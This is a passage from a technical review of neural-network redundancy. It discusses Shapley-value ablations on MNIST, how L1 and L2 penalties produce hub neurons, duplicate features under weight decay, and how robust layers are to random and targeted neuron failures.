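When the whole hidden layer is off, only the output biases remain, so the network gives every picture the same label and gets about 10% right. If the intact network scores 97%, the neurons' Shapley values for overall accuracy add up to 0.87. With 200 neurons, that averages less than half a percentage point each.

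Scores for single digits are harder to interpret. *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST*, a worked example for the software that calculates these Shapley values, scores a digit by the share of its pictures that the network labels correctly. A network that answers "3" to every picture therefore gets a perfect score for 3s. If the network does this when the hidden layer is off, turning the neurons on can't improve that score, so their Shapley values for 3s add up to zero or slightly less. Single neurons can still have large positive or negative values for 3s, but these aren't comparable with their values for the other nine digits.

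### Does a falling D mean fewer working neurons?

$D$ fell as the layer widened in all three schemes, and it fell further with L1 or L2 than with no penalty.

The clearer of the two results is that the penalties reduced the effective number of neurons. At the same width, a lower $D$ always means a lower effective number, and even a small drop in $D$ can reduce it substantially. In a layer of 200, lowering $D$ from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the effective number from 69 to 41.

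The comparison between widths is less clear, because idle neurons also lower $D$. Compared with a layer of 50 that has 20 effective neurons and a $D$ of 0.77, a layer of 200 could look like this:

| Effective neurons at width 200 | $D$ at width 200 | Change in $D$ from width 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (same share of the layer) | 0.83 | Rises |
| 40 | 0.70 | Falls |
| 10 | 0.43 | Falls |

The fall in $D$ therefore shows that wider networks used a smaller share of their neurons, but not that they used fewer neurons. The narrowest layer could have at most five effective neurons, and the widest layer, with 200 neurons, would have fewer than five only if its $D$ fell below 0.30.

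### Removing the top 40 or the bottom 160

Dixit and colleagues' two removal tests on the 200-neuron networks gave these results:

| Training | Without the top 40 | Without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 | Accuracy falls to chance | No loss of accuracy |
| No penalty | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Slight loss of accuracy |

In the penalised networks, 40 of the 200 neurons were enough for the whole task, and the other 160 could not replace them.

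The 160 neurons could have been active but too weak to change which digit got the highest score. Yaguchi and colleagues' wider MNIST networks kept about 300 neurons when trained with Adam and L2. If Dixit and colleagues used similar settings, many of the 160 were probably still active.

Even in the network without a penalty, the top 40 neurons, a fifth of the layer, could do almost all of the task alone. Function was therefore less evenly distributed in this network than its 50% score might suggest. The main difference from the penalised networks is that its bottom 160 neurons could do part of the task alone as a partial backup, whereas the remaining neurons in the penalised networks provided no useful backup.

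### Are networks without a penalty more robust?

Dixit and colleagues take these results as evidence that networks trained without a penalty are more robust. That is true when the most important neurons are removed, but the penalised networks do slightly better when the least important 160 are removed. Most accidental damage would not be limited to either group, and Dixit and colleagues did not test random removal.

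The top-40 test also removes all the neurons that a penalised network's function depends on, but only some of those that the unpenalised network's function depends on. Random removal would be more even, because removing 40 of 200 neurons at random takes away 20% of the total Shapley value on average, however the contributions are spread.

Concentrating the contribution in fewer neurons makes the loss of Shapley value vary more from one random choice of neurons to another, but it doesn't increase the average loss. If all 200 neurons contribute equally, the loss is always 20%. If 40 neurons share the whole contribution equally, random removal hits eight of them on average, and usually between four and 12, so the standard deviation of the loss is about 6 percentage points.

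The effect on accuracy also depends on how the 40 neurons work together. Compare two penalised networks:

- The first network works if at least 30 of its 40 important neurons remain. It would survive the random removal of 40 neurons from the layer more than 80% of the time.
- The second network needs all 40 important neurons. It would almost never survive the same damage.

Both networks would fail without their top 40 neurons and work without the other 160, as the penalised networks did in the experiment. We therefore can't tell from the published tests which kind of network L1 or L2 produced, or whether either penalised network would withstand random damage better than one trained without a penalty.

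A full set of ablation curves would help compare the penalties. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which compares learning rules on another task, deletes neurons at random, in order of weight size, and by a greedy method. The greedy method tests every remaining neuron, removes the one whose removal would lower accuracy most, and repeats. Because it ranks the neurons again after each removal, it can detect a backup neuron that becomes important only after the original is removed, which a single ranking of the intact layer might miss.

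### Why penalties produce hubs

The Shapley values for single digits help explain how the penalised networks worked with so few neurons. Some neurons, which Dixit and colleagues call hubs, contributed strongly to several digits. For example, a neuron that detects a loop near the top of a picture could help the network recognise both 8s and 9s.

Shenouda and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty on both layers favours this kind of sharing. Suppose two outputs need the same feature, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 4. The network could use one neuron for each output. To minimise the L2 cost, the first neuron would have an incoming and an outgoing weight of $\sqrt3$, and the second would have weights of 2 and 2. The total cost is

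$$(3 + 3) + (4 + 4) = 14.$$

Alternatively, one neuron could supply both outputs, with an incoming weight of $\sqrt5$ and outgoing weights of $3/\sqrt5$ and $4/\sqrt5$. The outputs receive exactly the same signals as before, but the cost is now

$$5 + \frac{9}{5} + \frac{16}{5} = 10.$$

Sharing a neuron lowers the penalty because the incoming weight is counted only once, and the reduction grows with the number of outputs. If ten outputs each need the feature with strength 1, the penalty is 20 for ten separate neurons and about 6.3 for one shared neuron.

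An L1 penalty on both layers also favours sharing. In the example with two outputs, the lowest L1 penalty is 7.46 with separate neurons and 5.29 with a shared one. This could explain why hubs appeared under both penalties. An L1 penalty on the outgoing weights alone would not favour sharing, because the outgoing weights would add up to 7 either way if each incoming weight stayed at 1.

Real outputs rarely need exactly the same feature. Shenouda and colleagues showed that sharing still lowers the penalised loss if two neurons serve different outputs and their incoming weights are close enough, with the threshold depending on the data and the penalty strength $\lambda$. In the example, sharing reduces the penalty by $4\lambda$, so it lowers the penalised loss if using one compromise feature increases the prediction error by less than that. With a stronger penalty, merging features that differ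 more also lowers the loss.

Hubs can make a network fragile, because losing one neuron can affect several digits. But copies of a neuron do not raise an L2 penalty on both layers, so a penalised network could have both hubs and backups for them. Removing all 40 top neurons at once would not reveal those backups, because it could remove every copy of a hub.

### L1 and L2 do not have a fixed order

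Shenouda and colleagues also tested sharing in a small simulation. They trained networks with 150 ReLU neurons on 50 artificial examples, each with two inputs and three outputs. A five-neuron network with random weights had supplied the correct outputs. They trained with Adam for two million steps and set each penalty as high as they could while the network still fitted every example.

| Penalty | Active neurons at the end | Sharing among outputs |
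|---|---|---|
| L2 (weight decay) | 5 | Every active neuron served all three outputs |
| L1 | 85 | Little |
| None | 130 | Not the main pattern |

The L2 network used the same number of neurons as the network that created the data. The test favoured sharing because the data contained shared features, but the other two networks fitted the same examples with less compact solutions. This suggests that the L2 penalty was responsible for the compactness.

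Nurisso and colleagues found the reverse, with L1 disconnecting most of the neurons and L2 disconnecting none, so neither penalty is always better at removing neurons.

Penalty strength is one likely reason. Shenouda and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ for L2 and $\lambda = 10^{-9}$ for L1. In their formula, the L2 penalty has a larger gradient than the L1 penalty for every weight above 0.001 in size. A stronger L1 penalty might have left fewer active neurons, but the network would no longer have fit all the examples.

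Dixit and colleagues do not report how strong their penalties were, so we can't use their results to decide whether L1 or L2 concentrates function more. Either penalty could have the larger effect just because it was set higher. Knowing the strengths would also help us tell whether the penalties changed how the networks solved the task or simply made many neurons too weak to matter.

They do not name the optimiser or the activation function either. The optimiser could matter, because Adam and SGD behaved so differently with the same L2 penalty in Mehta and colleagues' experiments. The activation function determines whether the theory applies, because the penalty calculations above assume a homogeneous one.

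*MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST* describes a separate example whose settings may resemble those of the main experiment. It trains 32 neurons with leaky ReLU and Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with no penalty. Leaky ReLU would satisfy the theory's assumption. But the example trains for only two passes through the data, or roughly 2,000 steps. If the main experiment was similarly short, its networks might still have been far from the lowest penalised loss, and the concentration would reflect the early effects of a penalty more than the optimal solution.

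No published replication of the width experiment seems to fill in these details. Repeating the experiment over a range of penalty strengths would take little compute because the networks are tiny. Comparing networks with the same accuracy would also make it easier to separate the penalty's effect from the effect of how well each network learned the task.

### When weight size shows a neuron's importance

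Dixit and colleagues compared each neuron's Shapley value with the size of its weights, and found that weight size was a better guide to importance in networks trained with a penalty than in those trained without one. *Beyond Feature Attribution* (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg that appears to contain an earlier version of the experiment, reports no correlation between importance and weights without a penalty. The published version is more cautious, and the difference matters because a weak correlation could still help someone choose which neurons to remove.

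Without a penalty, the size of a neuron's weights can be a poor guide to its importance. Suppose neuron A has incoming weights of length 10 and outgoing weights of length 0.1, while both lengths are 1 for neuron B. If both neurons use ReLU, they have equal strength, because the two lengths multiply to 1 in each case. Yet A looks ten times as important as B when judged by incoming weights, and a tenth as important when judged by outgoing weights. An L2 penalty favours equal incoming and outgoing lengths, so once training had balanced them, either measure would give A and B the same score.

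Penalties also remove weights that don't affect the network's output. The corner pixels in MNIST are black in every picture, so their value is always zero and the weights from these pixels get no gradient from the loss. Without a penalty, these weights keep their random starting values, which add to a neuron's total weight. L1 or L2 shrinks them, so the remaining weights better reflect what the neuron learned.

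A large weight can be unimportant if its neuron is rarely active or if another neuron cancels its effect. Penalties discourage cancellation, because two large opposing weights are penalised more than the small weight that could replace them. A neuron with a large weight can still be rarely active in a penalised network.

These differences affect pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting neurons or connections. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights is popular because it needs no ablation tests. *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019), an earlier attempt to choose neurons by Shapley value, notes that weight-based methods had some success but no proper theoretical basis. The MNIST results suggest that pruning by weight size is safer after training with a penalty. Without one, a neuron with small weights could be among the most important, so it makes sense to measure the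 damage from ablating it before deleting it permanently.

Larger image classifiers provide some support for keeping neurons with large weights. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) divided the weights of three networks into ten bands by size, removed the neurons in one band at a time, then retrained each network. In two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, removing the top band reduced accuracy to about 10% (chance), and 20 rounds of retraining did not restore it, though both networks recovered after losing any other band. LeNet, a much smaller network, also did badly without its top band but stayed above chance.

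That result is a little surprising for the ResNets, because they use batch normalisation, which can make the size of a filter's incoming weights almost irrelevant to its output. The test also measures whether retraining can replace a neuron, while the Shapley value measures the neuron's contribution before retraining. A neuron could therefore be important in the trained network and still be easy to replace.

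Even when weight size tracks importance perfectly, pruning by weight size can't identify duplicates, because ten equal copies of a useful neuron all have the same weights. Shenouda and colleagues used a method that can remove such duplicates. It recalculates the outgoing weights with a group lasso, setting as many neurons as possible to zero while keeping the layer's outputs almost unchanged.

They applied it to image classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. In the last hidden layer of VGG19, it reduced 512 neurons to 99, while accuracy changed only from 93.91% to 93.90%. Weight decay had therefore left more than 400 neurons that the layer could do without. Removing them barely reduced the penalty, as the network's total squared weight fell only from 3,823 to 3,817.

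In the last hidden layer of AlexNet, the same method reduced 4,096 neurons to 555 with a similarly small change in accuracy. This time the total squared weight fell by about 16%, from 1,142 to 961. Training had not reached the lowest L2 penalty for the function the network had learned, so at least some of the extra neurons added to the penalty.

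## Do wide networks fill up with copies of the same features?

Wide networks partly fill up with copies of the same features. As a network widens, the number of neurons it doesn't need usually grows faster than the width. In some image classifiers trained with weight decay, the last hidden layer holds several copies of the same information. But wider networks also use more neurons. Copying depends on the penalty, the starting weights and how closely the network fits its training data.

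### How fast surplus neurons grow

Casper and colleagues counted two kinds of surplus neuron as networks widened: prunable units, which can be removed safely, and linearly redundant units, which can be predicted from the rest. As far as they knew, they were the first to count both together. They trained most of their networks at five widths, from a quarter to four times the standard one. They summarised the growth with a gain $g$, the factor by which either count rises, on average, when the width doubles.

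A gain of 2 means that surplus neurons make up the same share of the network at every width. Casper and colleagues argued that an untrained network with random weights should have a gain of 2, so anything higher is an effect of training. Their trained networks had gains above 2 for both kinds of unit, with two exceptions: linear redundancy in Inception-v3, a large image classifier that they lacked the resources to train above its standard width, and prunability in ResNet56 classifiers trained on random labels.

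Most of the added neurons can be non-surplus even when the gain is above 2. If a layer of 100 neurons has 20 surplus ones and doubling its width brings a gain of 2.5, the wider layer has 50 surplus neurons and 150 others. The surplus share rises from 20% to 25%, but 70 of the 100 added neurons are not surplus. Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-surplus neurons rose with width in every network they trained, but less than doubled each time the width doubled.

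A wide network does not necessarily have surplus neurons just because a narrow one could do the same job. Casper and colleagues imagined data in which the first bit always shows whether the remaining bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. If the label equals that first bit, one neuron can copy it. With ten remaining bits, a network could instead use 1,024 neurons that each detect one pattern of those bits. Both networks label the data correctly, and the second could need all of its neurons.

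Growing redundancy does not show that a network has learned anything useful. When Casper and colleagues gave the training images random labels, networks of standard width or above memorised at least 99% of the labels, and linear redundancy still grew faster than width.

The trade-off between the two kinds of surplus depends on the variance of the starting weights, and it became clearer as networks widened. With one common method of setting those weights, widening an AlexNet classifier made it much more tolerant of random removal but barely raised the correlations between its filters. With another, the correlations rose a lot and the tolerance rose much less. Whether the weights came from a bell curve or a flat distribution made little difference.

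Weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects on these trends in AlexNet, whether used separately or all together. The gains were above 2 even without any of them. This seems hard to reconcile with the next experiments, in which copies appeared only with weight decay.

### Random subsets of the last layer

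Doimo and colleagues tested wide classifiers by keeping a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and zeroing the rest. They compared each damaged network with complete networks whose last hidden layer had the same number of neurons as the subset.

Above a certain size, a random subset did about as well as a complete network of that width. Doimo and colleagues measured the excess error, the gap between a subset's test error and that of 20 of the widest networks working together. For a large enough subset of $w$ neurons,

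$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}},$$

so a subset four times as large has half the excess error. Smaller subsets improved faster than this as they grew, which suggests that each added neuron was still bringing in information that the subset lacked.

| Task | Width of last layer | Threshold for a subset | Subsets of that size in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | About 50 | About 10 |
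| CIFAR-10 | 512 | About 100 | About 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | About 200 | About 5 |

The thresholds are approximate. Elsewhere in the same work, Doimo and colleagues put them at 64 for CIFAR-10 and 128 for CIFAR-100. The threshold also depends on the architecture. For DenseNet40, another type of classifier, it was about 350 on CIFAR-10.

Doimo and colleagues interpreted the square-root law as a result of averaging. If $n$ groups of neurons estimate the same features with independent noise, averaging their estimates shrinks the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. But it also shrinks the variance by a factor of $n$, and an error rate could follow either quantity, so the law would be weak evidence on its own. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found that excess error fell as $1/W$, where $W$ is the width, in networks trained without weight decay.

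Two further results support the interpretation. Subsets above the threshold fitted the training images almost perfectly by themselves. They also passed the prediction test described earlier, with an $R^2$ close to 1 and nearly uncorrelated errors.

### A copy here is a group of neurons

These tests show that the layer repeats its information, but not that any one neuron duplicates another. Two quite different layers could pass them.

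In the first, every neuron has many exact duplicates. Suppose there are 15 features, each carried by the same number of neurons. Picking neurons at random, it takes about 50 on average to include all 15 features, because later picks mostly repeat features already included. A threshold of 50 neurons is therefore consistent with only 15 different features.

In the second picture, every neuron carries a different mixture of the same 15 signals, plus a little noise. The activity of almost any subset of somewhat more than 15 neurons is then enough to reconstruct the rest. Doimo and colleagues say that added neurons copy features the layer already has, and that description fits both pictures.

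In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) attributes the repetition to the layer's low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the (possibly curved) surface that the layer's activity occupies. This number was 2 for MNIST, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100. Doimo argues that the task fixes the intrinsic dimension, so neurons added to the layer must encode the same information again. The work is a doctoral thesis from 2022, posted online in 2025, and its experiments on copying are largely those already described.

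A low intrinsic dimension allows a network to have linear copies, which are neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, but it doesn't force the network to have them. Suppose 100 neurons each respond to a different short stretch of a line. One coordinate gives a point's position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but no neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the others'. If a network does have copies, something in training must have produced them.

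Whether copies form seems to depend partly on the width of the whole network. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last layer of a narrow classifier, test error stayed about the same and the layer did not become redundant. When they widened the earlier layers of DenseNet40 and kept the last one at 128 neurons, copies appeared and were much smaller, with 16 random neurons able to fit the training set with an error below 0.5%. Earlier layers can apparently process the input enough that the last layer has few distinct signals to carry.

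### Weight decay and zero training error

Doimo and colleagues found that copying requires both weight decay and interpolation, which means that the network fits the training set with zero error.

To test the first condition, they retrained two wide CIFAR-10 classifiers without weight decay. The excess error of random subsets of neurons then fell faster than the square-root law predicts, as it had for subsets that were too small. The errors in predicting the rest of the layer also stayed correlated throughout training, whereas with weight decay the correlations had declined. Even large subsets lacked information that the other neurons shared.

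The evidence for the second condition comes partly from watching copies form during training. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlations fell until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, while subsets of 64 levelled off at about 0.5%. Doimo reports that test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9% over the same period.

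On ImageNet, a larger dataset, Doimo and colleagues widened the ResNet50 classifier until its last layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the standard number, but training error remained near 8% and no copies appeared. Even 4,096 of these neurons were not enough to reconstruct the whole layer. This is consistent with the idea that copies form only once a network has learned everything needed to fit the training data. But the ImageNet networks also had much weaker weight decay, 0.00004 compared with 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fitting the training data perfectly.

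Differences in method may explain why weight decay mattered so much here and so little in Casper and colleagues' experiments. They averaged linear redundancy over all layers, while Doimo and colleagues looked only at the last. Casper and colleagues also stopped training AlexNet when its accuracy on held-out images peaked, which may have been before it fitted every training image.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. Casper and colleagues ignored 5% of the variation in each layer when they counted redundant units. Suppose a network trained without weight decay has many weak, unneeded signals that together make up 4% of the variation. The count could ignore them, but they would still produce correlated errors in the other test. Weight decay could then remove these signals with little effect on the count and a large effect on the other test. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to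 the same networks.

### The pruned core also grows

In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a wide network is just the narrow solution plus unused weights. They trained networks from a tenth to five times the standard width. They repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer and measured accuracy, without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They called what remained the core.

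If the extra weights were unused, the core would stay the same size as the network widened. Multiplying the reported shares by the number of weights gives these results for a fully connected network trained on MNIST:

| Width relative to standard | Total weights | Share left in the core | Weights in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | About 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | About 64,000 |
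| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | About 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | About 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | About 622,000 |

The core of the widest network was larger than the entire network at twice the standard width. If the core had stayed the same size, it would have made up only 6% of the widest network. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the core made up between 53% and 55% of the network at every width tested, so it grew almost in proportion to the network.

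For the fully connected network, this agrees with the counts from Casper and colleagues. The removable share rose from about 29% to 68%, so the number of surplus weights grew faster than the network, while the number of weights in use also rose. In the residual network, the removable share stayed level, so surplus weights grew only in proportion to the network.

A growing core could still contain copies of the same features, because pruning by weight size does not specifically remove duplicates. The core is what this network uses, which can be much more than the task requires.

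Copies are an unlikely explanation here, though, because the two conditions that Doimo and colleagues identified were probably both missing. Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, and they stopped training the MNIST networks at a loss of 0.2 and the others when the loss on held-out images was lowest. The added weights in the core may have carried extra features, or the same features in a less compact form.

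Schoots and colleagues looked for a cause and found only partial explanations. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, the convolutional-layer weights that started smallest tended to stay smallest, which may set the share of removable weights before training begins. In the wider fully connected networks, the smallest weights stayed smallest less often than chance. Starting weights with higher variance gave somewhat larger cores, and the difference increased with width, but it was too small to explain the overall pattern.

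### Copies can form without weight decay

Small starting weights alone can produce copies. The incoming weights of many neurons turn to point in the same few directions, which researchers call condensation. Without biases, one ReLU neuron could then replace each group, as with the three rays that Jacot and colleagues found.

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) gives a reason why this should be common. All the neurons in a layer follow the same equation of motion during training and differ only in where they start. If the equation has fewer stable points than the layer has neurons, many neurons can end up at the same one. With small starting weights, this happens early in training. Consistent with this, Casper and colleagues found that small networks trained on artificial data with 10,000 inputs developed the most linear redundancy when their starting weights were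 smallest, even without weight decay. On data with ten inputs, the size of the starting weights made little difference.

The balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also affects whether it specialises. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) starts every neuron with the same feature and the same contribution to the output, but varies how its strength is divided between incoming and outgoing weights. This division doesn't change the network's initial function. With one division the neurons go on to specialise, and with the other they remain redundant, but both networks end with the same predictions.

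This may be because a neuron's incoming weights turn faster when they are short and its outgoing weight is large. The gradient that turns them is proportional to the outgoing weight, and longer incoming weights need a larger push to turn by the same angle. A neuron with incoming weights of length 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2 therefore turns 16 times as fast as one with incoming weights of length 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, although both have a strength (the product of the two) of 1. So two networks can compute the same function with different amounts of copying for reasons unrelated to the task.

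With large starting weights, a network can fit its training data while its neurons hardly change direction, so condensation does not happen early. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) examines whether weight decay can cause it later in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and describes three stages. The network first fits the data quickly. Weight decay then shrinks the neurons, and over a longer period the surviving neurons gather into a few directions. The analysis relies on assumptions drawn from experiments, so it is not a complete proof.

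This is the closest recent support for Doimo and colleagues' claim that weight decay produces copies. It concerns individual neurons instead of random subsets, and the networks and measurements are different, so it is not a replication. No independent researchers seem to have repeated the random-subset experiment.

These findings show that copies can form without weight decay when the starting weights are small, though weight decay may still be necessary with the larger starting weights common in practice.

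### How weight decay could both concentrate and copy

The experiment by Dixit and colleagues seems to contradict these results. In their MNIST networks, an L2 penalty concentrated function in a minority of neurons, and 160 of the 200 neurons could do nothing useful alone. One hypothesis that would reconcile the results is that weight decay removes features the network does not need but leaves the needed ones duplicated.

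The first half follows from how weight decay works. Each neuron starts with random weights, so it picks up a random mixture of the previous layer's outputs. Much of that mixture is irrelevant but harmless, so the loss does little to remove it, but weight decay does. At the settings Doimo and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, weight decay would shrink a weight that received no gradient from the loss by a factor of more than 100 million over the training run. This leaves a smaller set of signals that the loss keeps restoring, and a random subset of neurons can capture these more easily.

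The second half follows from the splitting test, in which an L2 penalty on both layers was the same for one neuron as for several weaker copies. Once only useful features remain, the penalty does not push the network to use fewer neurons for each one. The VGG19 classifier described earlier fits this well, since removing its roughly 400 dispensable neurons hardly changed the penalty.

A single layer could then produce both sets of results. Suppose 160 of its 200 neurons are idle and the other 40 carry ten features, with four copies of each:

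- Removing the 40 active neurons destroys the function, and removing the 160 idle ones does no harm, as Dixit and colleagues found.
- A random subset of 100 neurons includes at least one copy of all ten features about half the time. A subset of 150 does so about 96% of the time.

Most neurons in the layer do nothing, so its function is concentrated in the rest. Those working neurons duplicate one another, so the layer is also redundant. Dixit and colleagues removed all 40 important neurons at once, which would not reveal the duplicates.

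The hypothesis also fits the findings on networks without a penalty. Dixit and colleagues found that function was more evenly spread in these networks, while Doimo and colleagues found that the networks lacked copies. Both can be true if many neurons contribute but each contributes something partly different, so that the layer is distributed without being very redundant.

L1 should leave fewer copies than L2, because an L1 penalty on both layers is larger for several copies of a neuron than for a single neuron doing the same job. Dixit and colleagues found that removing the top 40 neurons did more damage under L1 than under L2. This could be because L1 left fewer backups, or because their L1 penalty was stronger.

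### Other explanations for the contrast

No experiment has tested this hypothesis directly, and the studies differ in many other ways:

| Study | Networks | What they measured | Penalty | Fit to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | One hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons | Shapley values and targeted removal | L1, L2 or none; strength not reported | Not reported |
| Doimo and colleagues | Last layer of deep networks, mostly 512 to 1,024 neurons | Random subsets and linear prediction | Weight decay, 0.0005 or more where copies appeared | Zero error where copies appeared |
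| Casper and colleagues | Many architectures, all layers | Random removal and PCA | Varied; on or off in AlexNet | Varied |
| Schoots and colleagues | Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks | Pruning weights by size | None | Stopped early |

Even without the hypothesis, the choice of optimiser could explain much of the contrast. In the training experiments described earlier, SGD with weight decay usually kept every unit active, while Adam with an L2 penalty switched many off. Doimo and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with SGD. If Dixit and colleagues used Adam, as the worked example for their software does, their networks may have had many idle neurons where SGD would have left active copies.

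Another possible explanation is that Dixit and colleagues' widest layer, with 200 neurons, was too narrow for copying to become obvious. They found that about 50 hidden neurons were just sufficient for their task, so that layer had room for roughly four sets of features. Doimo and colleagues' MNIST layer had room for about ten sets, and its task of telling odd digits from even ones is easier than naming all ten digits.

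Depth also matters, because a single hidden layer must extract every feature from the pixels, whereas the last layer of a deep classifier receives features that earlier layers have refined. The earlier layers can simplify the information until a few signals are enough for the final decision. The convolutional classifiers also used batch normalisation, so the splitting test applies to them only loosely.

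Doimo and colleagues used a small search to choose a weight decay strength that gave good accuracy. A much stronger penalty could remove useful features, and a much weaker one could leave the random mixtures in place. Dixit and colleagues may have used a penalty that was too strong or too weak in this way.

A direct test would be to train the same network with SGD and with Adam over a range of L2 strengths, then count its features and its active neurons separately. If the hypothesis is right, a stronger penalty should reduce the number of features, while the number of neurons carrying each one should depend mainly on width, starting weights and optimiser. An L1 penalty should leave fewer neurons per feature than L2 at the same accuracy.

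## Does redundancy protect a network when parts are damaged?

Redundancy protects a network well if neurons fail at random and independently, but much less if an attacker chooses which neurons to remove or if all the copies of a feature fail together. Spreading a function over more neurons also helps against targeted removal. An attacker who removes 20 neurons can destroy a function that depends on only those 20, but would leave most of a function that depends on 200. Under random damage, both functions lose the same share of their output on average.

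### Random and targeted removal

Take a layer of 200 neurons whose contributions add up to an output of 1. In the distributed version, every neuron contributes 0.005. In the concentrated version, 20 neurons contribute 0.05 each and the other 180 contribute nothing. Each neuron fails independently with probability $q = 0.2$, and a failed neuron outputs zero. If $n$ neurons share the output equally, what survives has

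$$\text{mean} = 1 - q, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

| | 200 neurons contribute | 20 neurons contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Average output after random failures | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Output after an attacker removes the top 40 | 0.80 | 0 |

Whether the extra variation in the concentrated layer does any harm depends on how much of the output the rest of the network needs:

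| Output needed | Chance of working, 200 neurons | Chance of working, 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.60 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| At least 0.70 | 99.97% | 91% |
| At least 0.85 | 4% | 41% |

Spreading the output over more neurons makes failure rarer if the network can tolerate a larger-than-average loss. If it can't, spreading makes failure almost certain, because the distributed layer's output stays close to 0.80. The concentrated layer does better in the last row because it sometimes loses only two or three of its 20 working neurons.

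The two kinds of removal can therefore give opposite results on the same network. Dixit and colleagues removed the most important neurons in their MNIST tests, while Doimo and colleagues kept random subsets, so a layer could fail the first test and pass the second.

### How many copies are enough?

Copies work differently from a shared sum, because a function with copies survives as long as one copy does. Suppose that exactly 40 of the 200 neurons fail at random. A function held by one neuron fails with probability 40/200, or 20%. If any one of three interchangeable neurons is enough, all three must fail:

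$$\frac{40}{200}\times\frac{39}{199}\times\frac{38}{198} \approx 0.75\%.$$

If each neuron instead fails independently with probability 0.2, the answer is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

Most tasks need several features at once, which raises the risk. If a task needs ten features and each has one neuron, losing 40 neurons at random breaks the task about 90% of the time. With three copies of each feature, the figure is about 7%. More generally, to keep the chance of losing any of $F$ features below $\delta$, the layer needs about

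$$k = \frac{\log(F/\delta)}{\log(1/q)}$$

copies of each. For 100 features, a 1% risk and $q = 0.2$, this comes to 5.7, so six copies are enough. The number of copies grows slowly with the number of features, but six copies of 100 features fill 600 neurons. A layer of 200 would have room for only two copies of each, and random failures would then destroy at least one feature about 98% of the time. With a fixed width, every extra copy takes the place of a neuron that could have carried something else.

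An attacker who knows which neurons are copies can break the ten-feature task by removing three neurons, or 1.5% of the layer. Finding the copies may be hard, though, because perfect copies look unimportant when neurons are ablated one at a time.

### What the calculations assume

These calculations assume that neurons fail independently. On real hardware they often don't, because several neurons may share a chip or a block of memory. If the failures of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the surviving output rises from 0.03 to 0.13 for the distributed layer, and from 0.09 to 0.15 for the concentrated one. The average is still 0.80, but most of the benefit of spreading is lost. Similarly, if a shared fault disables all the copies of a feature 2% of the time, the risk of losing that feature cannot fall below 2%, however many copies there are.

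The first calculation also assumes that contributions add up and have the same sign, so it is badly wrong when neurons cancel one another. In the example from Casper and colleagues, two duplicate neurons had outgoing weights of 50 and −49, so losing the second multiplied the signal by 50. The assumption can also fail in later layers, where a neuron with a threshold may respond to a 20% loss by switching off completely or not changing at all.

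Finally, nobody retrains or adjusts the network after the damage, though even a simple adjustment would help. If an engineer knows that about 20% of the neurons have failed, multiplying the surviving output by 1.25 restores its average to 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.035 for the distributed layer and 0.11 for the concentrated one, so how widely function is distributed matters more after this correction than before it.

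### A guarantee against any set of failures

Engineers who build networks for aircraft or vehicles may want a guarantee that holds whichever neurons fail. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived one for networks that must keep working without any retraining. Suppose the user can accept an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the intact network's error is at most $\varepsilon'$, and every neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer, the network tolerates the loss of any

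$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{v_{\max}}$$

neurons, where $v_{\max}$ is the size of the largest outgoing weight. The reason is simple. A dead neuron takes away at most $v_{\max}$ from the output, so $N_{\text{fail}}$ dead neurons take away at most $N_{\text{fail}}v_{\max}$, and the spare accuracy $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$ has to cover that loss.

With a spare accuracy of 0.2, the bound guarantees that the distributed layer can lose any 40 neurons, because its largest weight is 0.005. The concentrated layer, with weights of 0.05, can safely lose any four. The bound is tight in the worst case, when the failed neurons all have the largest weight and the input drives them all close to 1. Random damage is often less harmful than this. If 40 of the 200 neurons fail at random, the concentrated layer loses four or fewer of its working neurons more than 60% of the time.

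Smaller weights increase this tolerance, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that a network with smaller weights needs more neurons to reach the same total. If a designer replaces each neuron with ten copies that each have a tenth of the outgoing weight, the layer is guaranteed to tolerate ten times as many losses, but it is also ten times as wide, so the guarantee covers the same fraction of the layer as before.

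In a deeper network, damage in an early layer passes through every later one. At each later layer, the bound on the error grows by a factor of up to

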